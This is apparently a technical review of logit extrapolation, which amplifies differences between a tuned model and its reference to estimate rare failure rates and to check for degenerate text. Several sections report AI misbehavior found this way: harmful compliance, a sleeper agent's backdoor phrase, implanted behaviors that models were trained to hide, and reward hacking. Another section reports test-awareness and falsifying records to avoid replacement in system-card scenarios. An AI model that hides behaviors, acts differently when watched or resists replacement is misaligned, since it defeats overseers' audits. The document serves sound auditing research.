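The theory of diffusion guidance applies only in part to language models. Language models have no noise levels that could be mismatched, and mixing their logits always gives valid probabilities. In diffusion models, by contrast, Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two learned predictions need not correspond to any classifier. The overshoot does carry over to language models, because it is already present in the geometric mixture. In the example with two peaks, a perfect sampler of that mixture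 at λ = 2 would land even farther from the original data than guidance does.

The findings about the cutoff transfer most directly, since they depend on the arithmetic, and Brzozowski and colleagues observed them in fine-tuned models. A fair test of extrapolation on an aligned model would apply the same cutoff at λ = 1 and include a run that always picks the most likely token. An aligned model and its reference also have an advantage over most of the older pairs because they share their pretraining, so much of what they have in common cancels. They still differ in any style the preference data happened to favor. The *DExperts* results suggest correcting this by using a reference tuned on less preferred answers in the same style.

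## Amplified models checked against direct counts of behavior

Auditors extrapolate because a behavior too rare to find by ordinary sampling can become common in an amplified model. Rare failures matter once a model has many users, since a one-in-a-million failure should occur about once a day at a million queries a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

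Some audits also counted the rare behavior directly in up to 200,000 ordinary samples. These counts show how predictably a model changes as λ moves outside the range.

### Making a rare behavior common

In August 2025, Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire tested a method now called logit diff amplification, which is ordinary extrapolation with λ above 1.

| Behavior | Model | λ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
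|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | OLMo 2 1B | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model's hidden phrase, without its trigger | Open-source "sleeper agent" | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first case, the test question was about a marriage, not medicine. Across several mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. Aranguri and McGrath found these answers notably coherent, partly because the sampler in the first two cases drew only from the most likely tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. This restriction may also have enlarged the increase, since a harmful token just outside that group can't appear without amplification but can after a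 slight amount. The backdoor test sampled from the full distribution and still showed a 100-fold increase.

The OLMo case allows a rough check against later training. If the logits had changed at a constant speed, λ = 20 would have extrapolated the early checkpoint to the end of the run. At λ = 21, the amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained model, which complied in 1 of 100 samples. Amplification therefore detected a real change early but overestimated its size.

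Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviors and warns that it overestimates how often they occur. Its success with the backdoor also depended on the sleeper agent occasionally producing its phrase without the trigger, so a better-hidden backdoor might leave less to amplify.

### Turning amplified failures into a rate

Two later methods try to recover the true rate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, sampled from mixtures of Qwen3-4B and a less safe variant. (A rollout is one sampled response or conversation.) Every mixture lay between the variant, at λ = 0, and the original model, at λ = 1. They measured how often the mixtures complied with a harmful request, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate wherever it was below 50%, and extended the line to λ = 1. This method, called logit-path extrapolation, extrapolates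 only the trend in the rate, not the model.

They tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 samples, and the others produced none. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. This comparison measures only how well the method ranks requests by risk, so its estimated rates could still be far from the true ones.

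Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which Reichherzer and colleagues published in October 2026, is a stricter test because it compares estimated rates with direct counts. It also extrapolates, but beyond the reference model. In their running example, the comparison of two secret tokens, they measured the failure rate at four values of λ from −3 to −4.5, with 1,024 responses each. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the four rates and extended it back to λ = 0 and λ = 1. It came within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts, which had taken about 87 times as many responses. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of this agreement to luck, since the line already failed just outside the range of λ to which they had fitted it.

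Their finished method needs only one amplified measurement, because the failures in it also show how fast the rate is changing. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so

slope of log failure rate = average over failing responses of (slope of the response's log-probability)

For a single response, the slope with respect to λ is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes its log ratio minus the average log ratio at that step, where the average is weighted by the current mixture's probabilities. The two models already compute these numbers when they generate the response. In the running example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at λ = −4.5, and those 124 gave both the rate and the slope.

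### Why the trend is straight and then bends

If a failure depends on a single token, each equal step in λ multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. While failures are rare, odds and probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the failure rate P follows a nearly straight line as λ increases. As P approaches 1, the curve saturates, and its slope shrinks to 1 − P times its original value.

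A line drawn too close to saturation is too flat, so it overestimates the rate when extended back. In this simple model, with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a slope measured where 1% of responses fail gives an estimate 6% too high. A slope measured at 12% gives nearly three times the true rate, and one measured at 50% gives about 160 times the true rate.

In one ALE task, the model had to write code that handles a web address, and at the chosen λ it failed 698 times out of 1,024. Extending the slope from there would have overestimated the two direct counts by factors of 10.8 and 71, close to the 9 and 44 that the single-token model predicts. Reichherzer and colleagues also moved their measurements for 35 other estimates one unit of λ further from the reference model, and only 6 estimates stayed within a factor of three of the direct count. When they moved the measurements two units closer to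 the reference model, 29 did.

Responses with many tokens don't have to follow a straight line at all. The curvature of the log failure rate is

variance of the slopes among failing responses − average total variance of the log ratio over their steps

The first term bends the curve up when some failures grow faster than others, because the faster-growing ones come to dominate the total. The second term bends it down, as saturation does. The curve stays straight only where the two terms nearly cancel or are both small. Reichherzer and colleagues treat the straight segment as an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

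### Six fine-tunes on one scale

ALE uses the KL divergence between the amplified model and the reference model to choose where to measure, which requires no labeled responses. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on the same prompt, three trained toward secure code and three toward insecure code. The six curves spread apart when they plotted the failure rate against the extrapolation weight, partly because longer training had moved the logits further. The curves roughly coincided when they plotted the failure rate against KL divergence instead, over a rise of about 10,000-fold in the failure rate.

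There is a reason to expect this. If the reference model fails with probability q, then any model that fails with probability P has a divergence from it of at least

P × log(P/q) + (1 − P) × log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

Raising a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes at least 0.04 nats, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes at least 0.6. The divergence equals this minimum when amplification changes how often the model fails but does not change the mix of failing responses or the mix of other responses. All six fine-tunes started from the same q, so near that minimum the same divergence implies the same failure rate. On another prompt, q would be different and so would the curve. In longer responses, amplification is also more likely to change wording unrelated to the failure, which adds to the divergence.

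ALE uses a few dozen to 128 unlabeled responses at each λ to estimate the divergence, infers the approximate shape of the failure curve, and measures at the far end of the curve's straight part. In the running example, this gave λ = −4.5, the end of the window the researchers had picked by eye.

### How close the estimates came

ALE produced 41 estimates that Reichherzer and colleagues could compare with direct counts, and 37 of them were within a factor of three. Of these estimates, 29 were for short expressions and 12 were for complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. The table compares ALE's estimate with two others that use reweighting, which weights each failure in the amplified sample by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the amplified one. The typical error is the median factor by which estimates were too high or too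 low, and the spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to count varied.

| Estimate | Expressions: typical error | Expressions: spread | Functions: typical error | Functions: spread | Labeled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from one amplified sample | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting the same sample | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting at a λ chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

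The last method adapts the procedure Angell and colleagues use to choose their amplified model. ALE's estimates were also better than a line through four measurements. On the same 32 targets and with the same total number of labels, the typical error was 2.11 for the line and 1.35 for the single-sample slope.

The figure of 37 out of 41 somewhat overstates how well ALE did. It leaves out the web-address task because ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail. The researchers added that rule after they had made the direct count for this task. Counting the task's two estimates as misses would make the result 37 out of 43. Each comparison also required at least five failures in the direct count, which excludes the rarest behaviors. All of the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model that wrote short pieces of code for fixed prompts.

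Even so, such small errors over such large distances would be unlikely if extrapolated logits behaved erratically. For these tasks, the models past the reference end changed smoothly enough to predict rates hundreds or thousands of times lower.

### Failures that amplification leaves out

An amplified model can fail often and still rarely produce the original model's most common failures. A reader gave an example in a comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe variant often says "numbskull" but not "buffoon". Mixing in the variant makes "numbskull" common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before. Extrapolating from the trend then gives an estimated insult rate of 1 in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million.

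Reichherzer and colleagues measured this problem as coverage, the share of failing programs from the direct count that also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives five of the twelve CWEval results. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count.

| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate (failures) | Slope estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count | Coverage |
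|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup, later | 0.012% (21) | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Reading a YAML file, step 8 | 0.010% (5) | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Reading a YAML file, step 9 | 0.008% (8) | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption setup, earlier | 0.39% (20) | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Encryption key size, earlier | 0.72% (37) | 1.21 | 0.94 | 100% |

Reweighting was usually the more accurate method when coverage was high, but when coverage was low it was far off, by a factor of 77 in the first row. Reweighting is correct on average over many repeated samples, but in any single sample it can't assign weight to a failure that the sample doesn't contain. If such a failure does appear, its weight can be so large that the estimate jumps far above the true rate.

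The YAML task shows that the two sets of failures can differ. Fine-tuning taught the model to load files with a safe function, so amplification in the opposite direction brings back the unsafe one. But all 13 failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe function. They failed the benchmark's security test because they didn't catch an error that a malicious file triggers. Fine-tuning had removed the dangerous failure but not this milder one, which it had never targeted. The slope estimate at step 8 may therefore be close partly by coincidence, since it came from a sample that contained none of the programs in the direct count.

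Making failures even more common can reduce coverage further. When the researchers moved the measurement two units of λ further out, reweighted estimates for short expressions stayed within a factor of three of all 35 direct counts. At three units, the typical error was still small, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single response had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at two units, and it was missing from the sample at three. An auditor without a direct count could not have detected this, because measuring coverage requires failures collected from the target model.

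### Repetition at the extreme

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied what a model writes when sampling pushes a score far beyond its usual range. They used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and favored text with high reading difficulty by multiplying each completion's probability by an exponential of its score. This is the same reweighting as in the geometric mixture, with reading difficulty in place of the log ratio. They sampled whole completions with a Markov chain, so the token-by-token approximation does not affect the result.

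The highest scores went to text such as a character's name followed by the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The difficulty score rises with the average number of characters per word, so one very long word scores high. The language model also gave these completions a high probability, because another "ru" is easy to predict after enough repetitions. A plausibility cutoff would therefore keep it.

This is a very simple case of reward failure. The score was meant to find difficult writing, but the items with the most extreme scores contain no writing. An auditor who amplifies a log ratio runs a similar risk, because the most extreme responses may show only what is easiest to exaggerate.

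### What amplified text reveals about training

Amplified text is good evidence of what tuning changed but poor evidence of how the deployed model usually behaves. Brzozowski and colleagues could check both points because they knew what was in the training data. They tested contrastive decoding diffing, their method for finding the content of a narrow fine-tune, on 20 models. Each model had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents containing false facts about one of five subjects, such as baking or drug approval. They gave each model an empty prompt or a single vague word such as "The", without the usual chat format, and extrapolated to λ = 2 with a plausibility cutoff. Another model summarized 50 of these outputs, and a grader compared the summary with the false facts.

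For 16 of the 20 models, the summary averaged at least 4 out of 5, a score that requires several exact names, numbers or other details. A competing method that reads the models' internal activations reached that level for one model. Amplification was only part of the reason for the success. In the sweep described earlier, raising λ from 1 to 2 with this cutoff improved Gemma-3-1B's score only modestly but nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's. With a looser cutoff of 0.05, Qwen3-32B reached 4.00 at λ = 11.

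The outputs also mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert invented by the model that wrote the synthetic training documents. That model had often used her name whatever the subject, which was an unintended pattern in the data. Brzozowski and colleagues compared how often her name appeared in the documents and in the amplified text.

| Subject of the documents | Training documents with the name (%) | Amplified outputs with the name (%) |
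|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| Code comments | 52.9 | 35.5 |
| Roman concrete | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6 | 25.0 |
| Cake baking | 0.5 | 49.0 |

Dr. Rodriguez's name was present in all five sets of documents, and amplification revealed it every time. But its frequency in the amplified text was a poor guide to its frequency in the data. An auditor might have concluded that half of the baking documents mentioned Dr. Rodriguez, when only 1 in 200 did. In a separate test on five models trained with written-out reasoning, amplification identified the subject matter each time but failed to reveal the reasoning in three.

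*Diff Mining* (2026) finds similar traces by comparing the two models' logits on ordinary text, without sampling from an amplified model. It identifies tokens that reflect the fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests amplified logit differences on 56 models, which have 14 kinds of implanted behavior among them and were all trained not to confess to it. The method did about as well as one that analyzes the change in the models' weights. It also worked without the original model, using a copy of the tested model with a safety prompt as the reference.

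Developers have applied amplification to a large commercial model before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares that model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and an earlier training snapshot in artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often than the earlier models that it was being tested. The version amplified at λ = 2 did so more often still, and often sooner. In one scenario, the amplified model identified the situation as a test, while the released model treated it as real.

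Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it doesn't say so. Amplified text alone can't establish that, because extrapolation might have created the remark from a general increase in suspicion. A separate experiment gives the interpretation some support. When the researchers suppressed internal representations linked to being tested, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases in these scenarios, compared with none before. In at least one of those cases, its normal answer had not mentioned a test. The effect was small or absent on other sets of scenarios.

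The amplified model was also noticeably blunter. When a user stated something false, it sometimes opened by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training that made the model less likely to flatter users, and warns that such training could make a model rude if taken too far. The released model had moved in that direction too, but its bluntness can be measured only from its own answers.

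## How to test an extrapolated model for degeneration

No single score detects every way an extrapolated model can degenerate. For example, a benchmark that grades only final answers can miss stray tokens, and a repetition count can miss gibberish. The procedure below combines tests from separate studies, and the combination is unproven.

### Check both ends of the range

The extrapolated model should match the reference model when λ is 0 and the aligned model when λ is 1. Comparing the probabilities of every token on some fixed text tests this more reliably than comparing sampled answers, which can differ by chance. Differences larger than rounding error can mean that the two models received different prompt formats or that their vocabularies list tokens in a different order.

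Some mistakes pass this check, such as mixing probabilities instead of logits, which gives the right result at both ends but the wrong one everywhere else. A calculation with a known answer catches this mistake. In the earlier three-token example, λ = 2 should give 0.842, 0.115 and 0.043. Rounding errors also grow with λ, so if the models run with compressed weights, it is worth repeating the test of the largest λ at full precision.

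### Sweep λ and change nothing else

Each run should use the same prompts, prompt format, temperature and length limit at every λ. One run should sample at temperature 1 from the full distribution, so that rare junk tokens can appear. A second should use the settings planned for deployment.

Small steps in λ matter because the useful range can be narrow. In the D²-OPD experiments, Fang and colleagues also ran a competing method, ExOPD, and the student scored 26.1% at λ = 1, 32.1% at λ = 1.25 and 23.3% at λ = 2. Testing only λ = 1 and λ = 2 would have made extrapolation look purely harmful. Steps of 0.25 or less are sensible up to about λ = 2, and wider steps beyond that.

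The aligned model's rate of degenerate text is the baseline, because ordinary models degenerate too. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs when models wrote without a chat format. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. A 5% rate after extrapolation could therefore be a serious decline in quality for one model and an improvement for another.

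### Measure the distance from the aligned model

One way to test for degeneration is to compute, at each step, the KL divergence of the extrapolated next-token distribution from the aligned one. Both distributions are already available, and the test needs no labeled answers, like the unlabeled scan of Reichherzer and colleagues. The text must come from the extrapolated model, as in any check of the log ratio.

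It helps to report the largest values as well as the mean, because the mean can hide a rare large divergence. If 999 tokens each have a divergence of 0.005 nats and one has a divergence of 5, the mean is only 0.01. The 99.9th percentile is less erratic than the maximum and still picks up such cases.

Another useful test is to count how often the extrapolated model writes a token that is very unlikely under the aligned model, say with a probability below 0.0001. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) define a related measure, "leakage mass", as the total probability that a student gives to tokens that are very unlikely under its teacher. This measure doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws. With the extrapolated model as the student and the aligned model as the teacher, the leakage in the earlier junk-token example rises from 0.001% at λ = 1 to 0.5% at λ = 4. The calculation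 reveals this increase at a single step, whereas sampling would need hundreds of tokens.

Distance doesn't measure quality, because a real improvement also moves the model. Distance can also fail to reveal loops. Once a phrase has repeated several times, both models may predict the next repetition with near certainty, so the divergence between them falls almost to zero, and a long loop lowers the average for the whole answer. Averaging over only the first few hundred tokens of each answer reduces this effect.

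### Measure repetition, length and copying

Two papers from 2019 introduced measures of degeneration that researchers still use. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) defined seq-rep-n as

1 − (number of different n-token sequences) / (total number of n-token sequences)

It is 0 when no sequence of n tokens repeats and approaches 1 when the text gets stuck in a loop. The same paper defined rep/ℓ, the share of steps at which the model's most likely next token already occurs in the previous ℓ tokens. Ordinary text scores above zero on rep/ℓ because words such as "the" recur often.

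In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue web pages using several sampling methods. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase written at least three times. They also measured perplexity under GPT-2 itself.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.28 |
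| Always the most likely token | 1.5 | 73.66 |
| 40 most likely tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.86 |
| Most likely tokens with 95% of the probability | 13.1 | 0.36 |
| Full distribution | 22.7 | 0.22 |

Text sampled from the full distribution was slightly less repetitive than human text, but it was often incoherent. One passage invented the word "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. A low repetition score therefore doesn't show that text is good. Perplexity is too low for loops and too high for gibberish, so the useful measure is how far it moves in either direction from its value at λ = 1.

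A model can also loop more often without its average perplexity getting worse. Lee and colleagues studied models with parts removed to save memory. They counted an answer as degenerate if copies of one sequence of 4 to 16 tokens made up more than 30% of it. After one round of distillation, a reduced Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 21.7 and looped in 7.3% of its outputs. A different training objective cut looping to 1.7% of outputs but raised perplexity slightly, to 22.3. Anyone choosing by perplexity would have picked the model that looped four times as often. Average accuracy on standard tests was too similar to reveal the difference, at 60.4% and 60.0%.

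Length affects some repetition measures. A longer answer naturally reuses more phrases, so seq-rep-n can rise with λ just because answers get longer. Lee and colleagues therefore also use a diversity score that divides the number of different tokens by the number expected from random draws of the same length:

different tokens / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

Here C is the answer's length and V is the size of the vocabulary in use. A simpler correction is to compute seq-rep-n on only the first 200 tokens of every answer, but this misses loops that start later.

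The number of answers cut off at the length limit is a good measure of severe loops. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled answers of up to 4,096 tokens from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. People read 1,024 of the answers that reached the limit and found that 1,001 were loops. When they overruled the automatic label, the answer was usually a legitimate list or step-by-step search. The proportion of loops would probably be lower for reasoning models, which can use that many tokens for useful work.

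De Negri and colleagues also tested repetition rules, choosing each threshold so that it flagged about 5% of healthy answers. A version of seq-rep-n computed over a moving window caught 93% to 100% of the loops, depending on the model, and a low-entropy rule caught 84% to 100%. A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a sweep in which only 3% of answers loop, because most flagged answers would be healthy. A threshold that flags 1% of healthy answers at λ = 1 works better, especially if someone reads the flagged answers.

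Their study counted answers with loops that end on their own as healthy, so it can't show how well these rules catch such loops. Stricter detectors miss even more of the mild cases. The detector in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) is designed to catch only extreme repetition. It flags text that one token dominates, text made largely of repeated sequences, and text that ends in near-identical tokens.

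A language model can check for garbled text as well as loops. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) instructs its judge to flag sustained mechanical repetition, text too corrupted to read normally, and answers with no content. Its criteria exclude lists, code, formulas and multilingual text. A judge that follows these instructions should catch the gibberish that repetition counts miss, but it would probably pass an answer with one stray token. Counting characters from unexpected scripts, words missing from a dictionary and unusual capitals inside words helps find stray tokens.

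The share of the answer's eight-word sequences that also occur in the prompt measures copying. This measure would have detected the argument-rewriting model of Liu and colleagues when it reproduced its input at λ = 5. It misses light paraphrase, and it penalizes quotation even when the task calls for it. The baseline is again the value at λ = 1.

The final check is to record the average entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy can fall because the model has become more confident for good reasons, because it is looping, or because extrapolation has only sharpened its probabilities. Loops lower the average and gibberish raises it, so a model with both problems can have a normal average. Plotting entropy against position in the answer helps to distinguish the two problems.

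### Measure quality with something the training didn't use

The training reward is a poor measure of an extrapolated model's quality, because extrapolation pushes the model toward whatever scores well on that reward. The clearest sign of reward hacking in a sweep is a training reward that rises while an independent score falls, as in the length experiment of Liu and colleagues.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code with tests, provide one independent score. But they cover a narrow range of abilities, and a program that extracts the final number can mark a garbled solution as correct. A judge should therefore also compare the extrapolated model's whole answers with the aligned model's, with the order of each pair randomized.

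Pairwise judges can miss degeneration too. When Lee and colleagues had a large language model compare the distilled model that looped in 7.3% of its outputs with the one that looped in 1.7%, each won 40.1% of the comparisons and the rest were ties. A pairwise judge can't replace a repetition count, because a fault in one answer out of twenty barely changes the win rate.

The evidence on whether judges favor long answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a very small length bias in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns that other tasks and instructions could give different results. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of themselves. Llama and two other judges preferred the longer versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Since the results may depend on the test, it is safest to check the judge the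 sweep will use. One way is to add filler to some of the aligned model's answers and see whether the judge prefers the padded versions. Even with a neutral judge, it is best to report a length-adjusted win rate, since answer length often changes with λ.

People should then read some of the answers. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that statistics can't properly measure coherence. They collected 20 human ratings for each of 200 passages per sampling method, but a sweep can use fewer. At the two or three most promising values of λ, testers can mix 50 random answers with the 50 most extreme ones on the automatic measures, add answers from the aligned model, and hide from readers which answers are which. Readers will notice odd tone and subtle incoherence that no metric covers, but they will rarely see a fault that affects one answer in a thousand.

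### When extrapolation only changes the temperature

Tuning sometimes makes a model more confident without changing its preferences much. In the extreme case, the aligned logits are k times the reference logits at every step. The combined logits are then

λ × k × reference logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits = [1 + λ(k − 1)] × reference logits

Multiplying logits by a constant is the same as dividing the temperature by it. With k = 1.5 and λ = 3, the factor is 2.5, so the extrapolated model is the reference model at temperature 0.4, or equivalently the aligned model at temperature 0.6. Combining the two networks would take more compute to get the same result as lowering the temperature of one.

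The opposite case, where tuning flattened the probabilities, is more dangerous. With k = 0.8, the factor falls to zero at λ = 5 and every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. Above λ = 5, the factor is negative and the tokens that were least likely become the most likely.

Real tuning also changes which tokens the model prefers, but part of its effect can be sharpening. A lower temperature can raise benchmark scores and also cause loops. Every model in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) looped at low temperature, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. A sweep over λ can therefore produce higher scores and loops even when the log ratio has no fault.

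Comparing the extrapolated model with the aligned model at matched entropy separates the effect of sharpening from the effect of the log ratio's direction. For each λ, the tester adjusts the aligned model's temperature until both models have the same average entropy on the same fixed text, then has each write its own answers. If the models score equally well and loop equally often, extrapolation has added nothing useful beyond sharpening. If the extrapolated model still does better, the improvement comes from the direction of the log ratio. The entropy should be matched on fixed text because a few loops in a model's own answers could lower its average entropy.

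A quicker check is to decode with the single most likely token at each step. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so any difference from the aligned model's output must have another cause. Pure sharpening also produces a straight line with slope k − 1 when the log ratio is plotted against the reference log-probability for all tokens at one step.

In the D²-OPD experiments, Fang and colleagues checked whether lower entropy explained their students' gains. Their best students had relatively high entropy, so the gains didn't come from more concentrated probabilities.

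### Why trimming can hide the problem

Most chatbots sample only from high-probability tokens. A common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. A sampler that applies this rule after mixing uses the extrapolated probabilities, so it can't remove junk tokens that extrapolation has already made likely.

In the junk-token example, a 95% threshold removes the junk token up to λ = 5, where the good token alone has 95.7% of the probability. Just above that, the good token falls below the threshold, the junk token enters the group, and the sampler abruptly goes from never writing junk to writing it about once every 20 tokens. By λ = 6, the junk token has 23% of the probability. A sweep that used only trimmed sampling would show no junk until shortly before the collapse.

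Trimming unlikely tokens isn't enough in practice. Liu and colleagues sampled Zephyr's answer at λ = 10 from at most the 50 most likely tokens, with a 95% threshold and a temperature of 0.7, and the answer was still damaged.

The plausibility cutoff avoids this problem because it uses the aligned model's probabilities. For a fair comparison, the run at λ = 1 needs the same cutoff. A run without the cutoff is worth doing even when the deployed model will use it, because it shows how much the model depends on the cutoff.

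### How many answers to sample

Finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A model that produces no failures in 300 answers could still fail up to 1% of the time. With no failures in 2,000 answers, the number in Reichherzer and colleagues' running example, that limit would fall to 0.15%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without a failure.

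Comparing two rates also takes large samples. If 2% of answers loop at λ = 1 and 4% at λ = 1.5, 300 answers at each setting would produce about 6 and 12 loops, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 answers each, the counts would be about 40 and 80, and the difference would be clear. These calculations assume independent answers. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts contain less information than one answer to each of 300, because some prompts are much more likely to cause loops. De Negri and colleagues found that the same models looped in 3% to 9% of answers to one set of prompts but only 0.2% to 1.1% of answers to another.

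### Use retraining to find the cause

The tests so far can show that a model has become worse, but they can't reliably show why. To find the cause, one can train a new model at β/λ, for one λ where the sweep went wrong, and run the same tests on it. A similar decline in the new model points to reward failure, while good results point to approximation failure. A second training run, at the most promising λ, shows whether the sweep predicted the benefit correctly.

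The retrained model must have a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the aligned model does. Otherwise, the length of training or the learning rate may have limited its movement more than β did, as probably happened with Qwen2.5-7B. Repeating the original training with another random seed is also useful, because it shows how much two models differ by chance. The comparison with a retrained model is not possible for models trained without a KL penalty.

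Retraining may be too expensive for large models. Rerunning the bad setting with a plausibility cutoff is a partial substitute. If the fault disappears, inflated rare tokens probably caused it, which points to approximation failure. If the fault remains, it could be either kind of failure.

### A hypothetical sweep

Suppose a developer has a chat model aligned at β = 0.1 and wants to know whether to extrapolate. All the numbers here are invented. At each λ, the model answers 2,000 prompts once each, at temperature 1 and without trimming. A separate test covers 1,000 mathematics problems. "Very unlikely" tokens have a probability below 0.0001 under the aligned model. A judge compares each answer with one from the aligned model, and the win rates are adjusted for length. The last column gives the aligned model's win rate when its temperature is lowered to match the extrapolated model's entropy.

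| λ | Mean KL per token (nats) | Very unlikely tokens per 10,000 | Looping answers (%) | Average length (tokens) | Mathematics (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate at matched entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 400 | 62.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.25 | 0.002 | 9 | 1.0 | 425 | 63.0 | 54 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 0.008 | 9 | 1.1 | 450 | 63.4 | 57 | 52 |
| 1.75 | 0.018 | 11 | 1.3 | 490 | 62.9 | 58 | 53 |
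| 2 | 0.033 | 19 | 2.2 | 540 | 61.5 | 57 | 53 |
| 2.5 | 0.080 | 60 | 5.1 | 680 | 56.0 | 49 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 240 | 14.0 | 900 | 44.0 | 33 | 51 |

The win rate is highest at λ = 1.75, but each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so λ = 1.5, 1.75 and 2 are effectively tied. At λ = 2, the number of looping answers has risen from 20 to 44, which is probably not chance, and the model writes very unlikely tokens almost twice as often as at λ = 1. The mathematics scores don't help to choose among the three because they differ by less than their 3-point margin of error.

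When several settings tie, the smallest λ is the safest choice because it depends least on the log ratio being accurate. Here that is λ = 1.5, and its win rate is 5 points above the matched-entropy control, so sharpening explains only part of the improvement.

The developer then tests λ = 1.5 on 2,000 new prompts, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. The win rate is 56%, and 23 answers loop. A search finds no stray characters, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Readers find the answers somewhat wordier but notice no other change.

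To learn why quality fell at higher λ, the developer retrains at β = 0.1/2.5 = 0.04. The new model has moved further from the reference model than the aligned one did, so this is a fair test. It wins 51% of comparisons, close to the 49% at λ = 2.5, but 1.2% of its answers loop, compared with 5.1%. The win rate therefore fell mostly because the reward failed, while the loops come from the approximation. Training at β = 0.04 would avoid the loops but wouldn't produce a better model, so the developer keeps λ = 1.5. If running two networks costs too much, the next step is to train one model at β = 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.067 and run the same tests on it.
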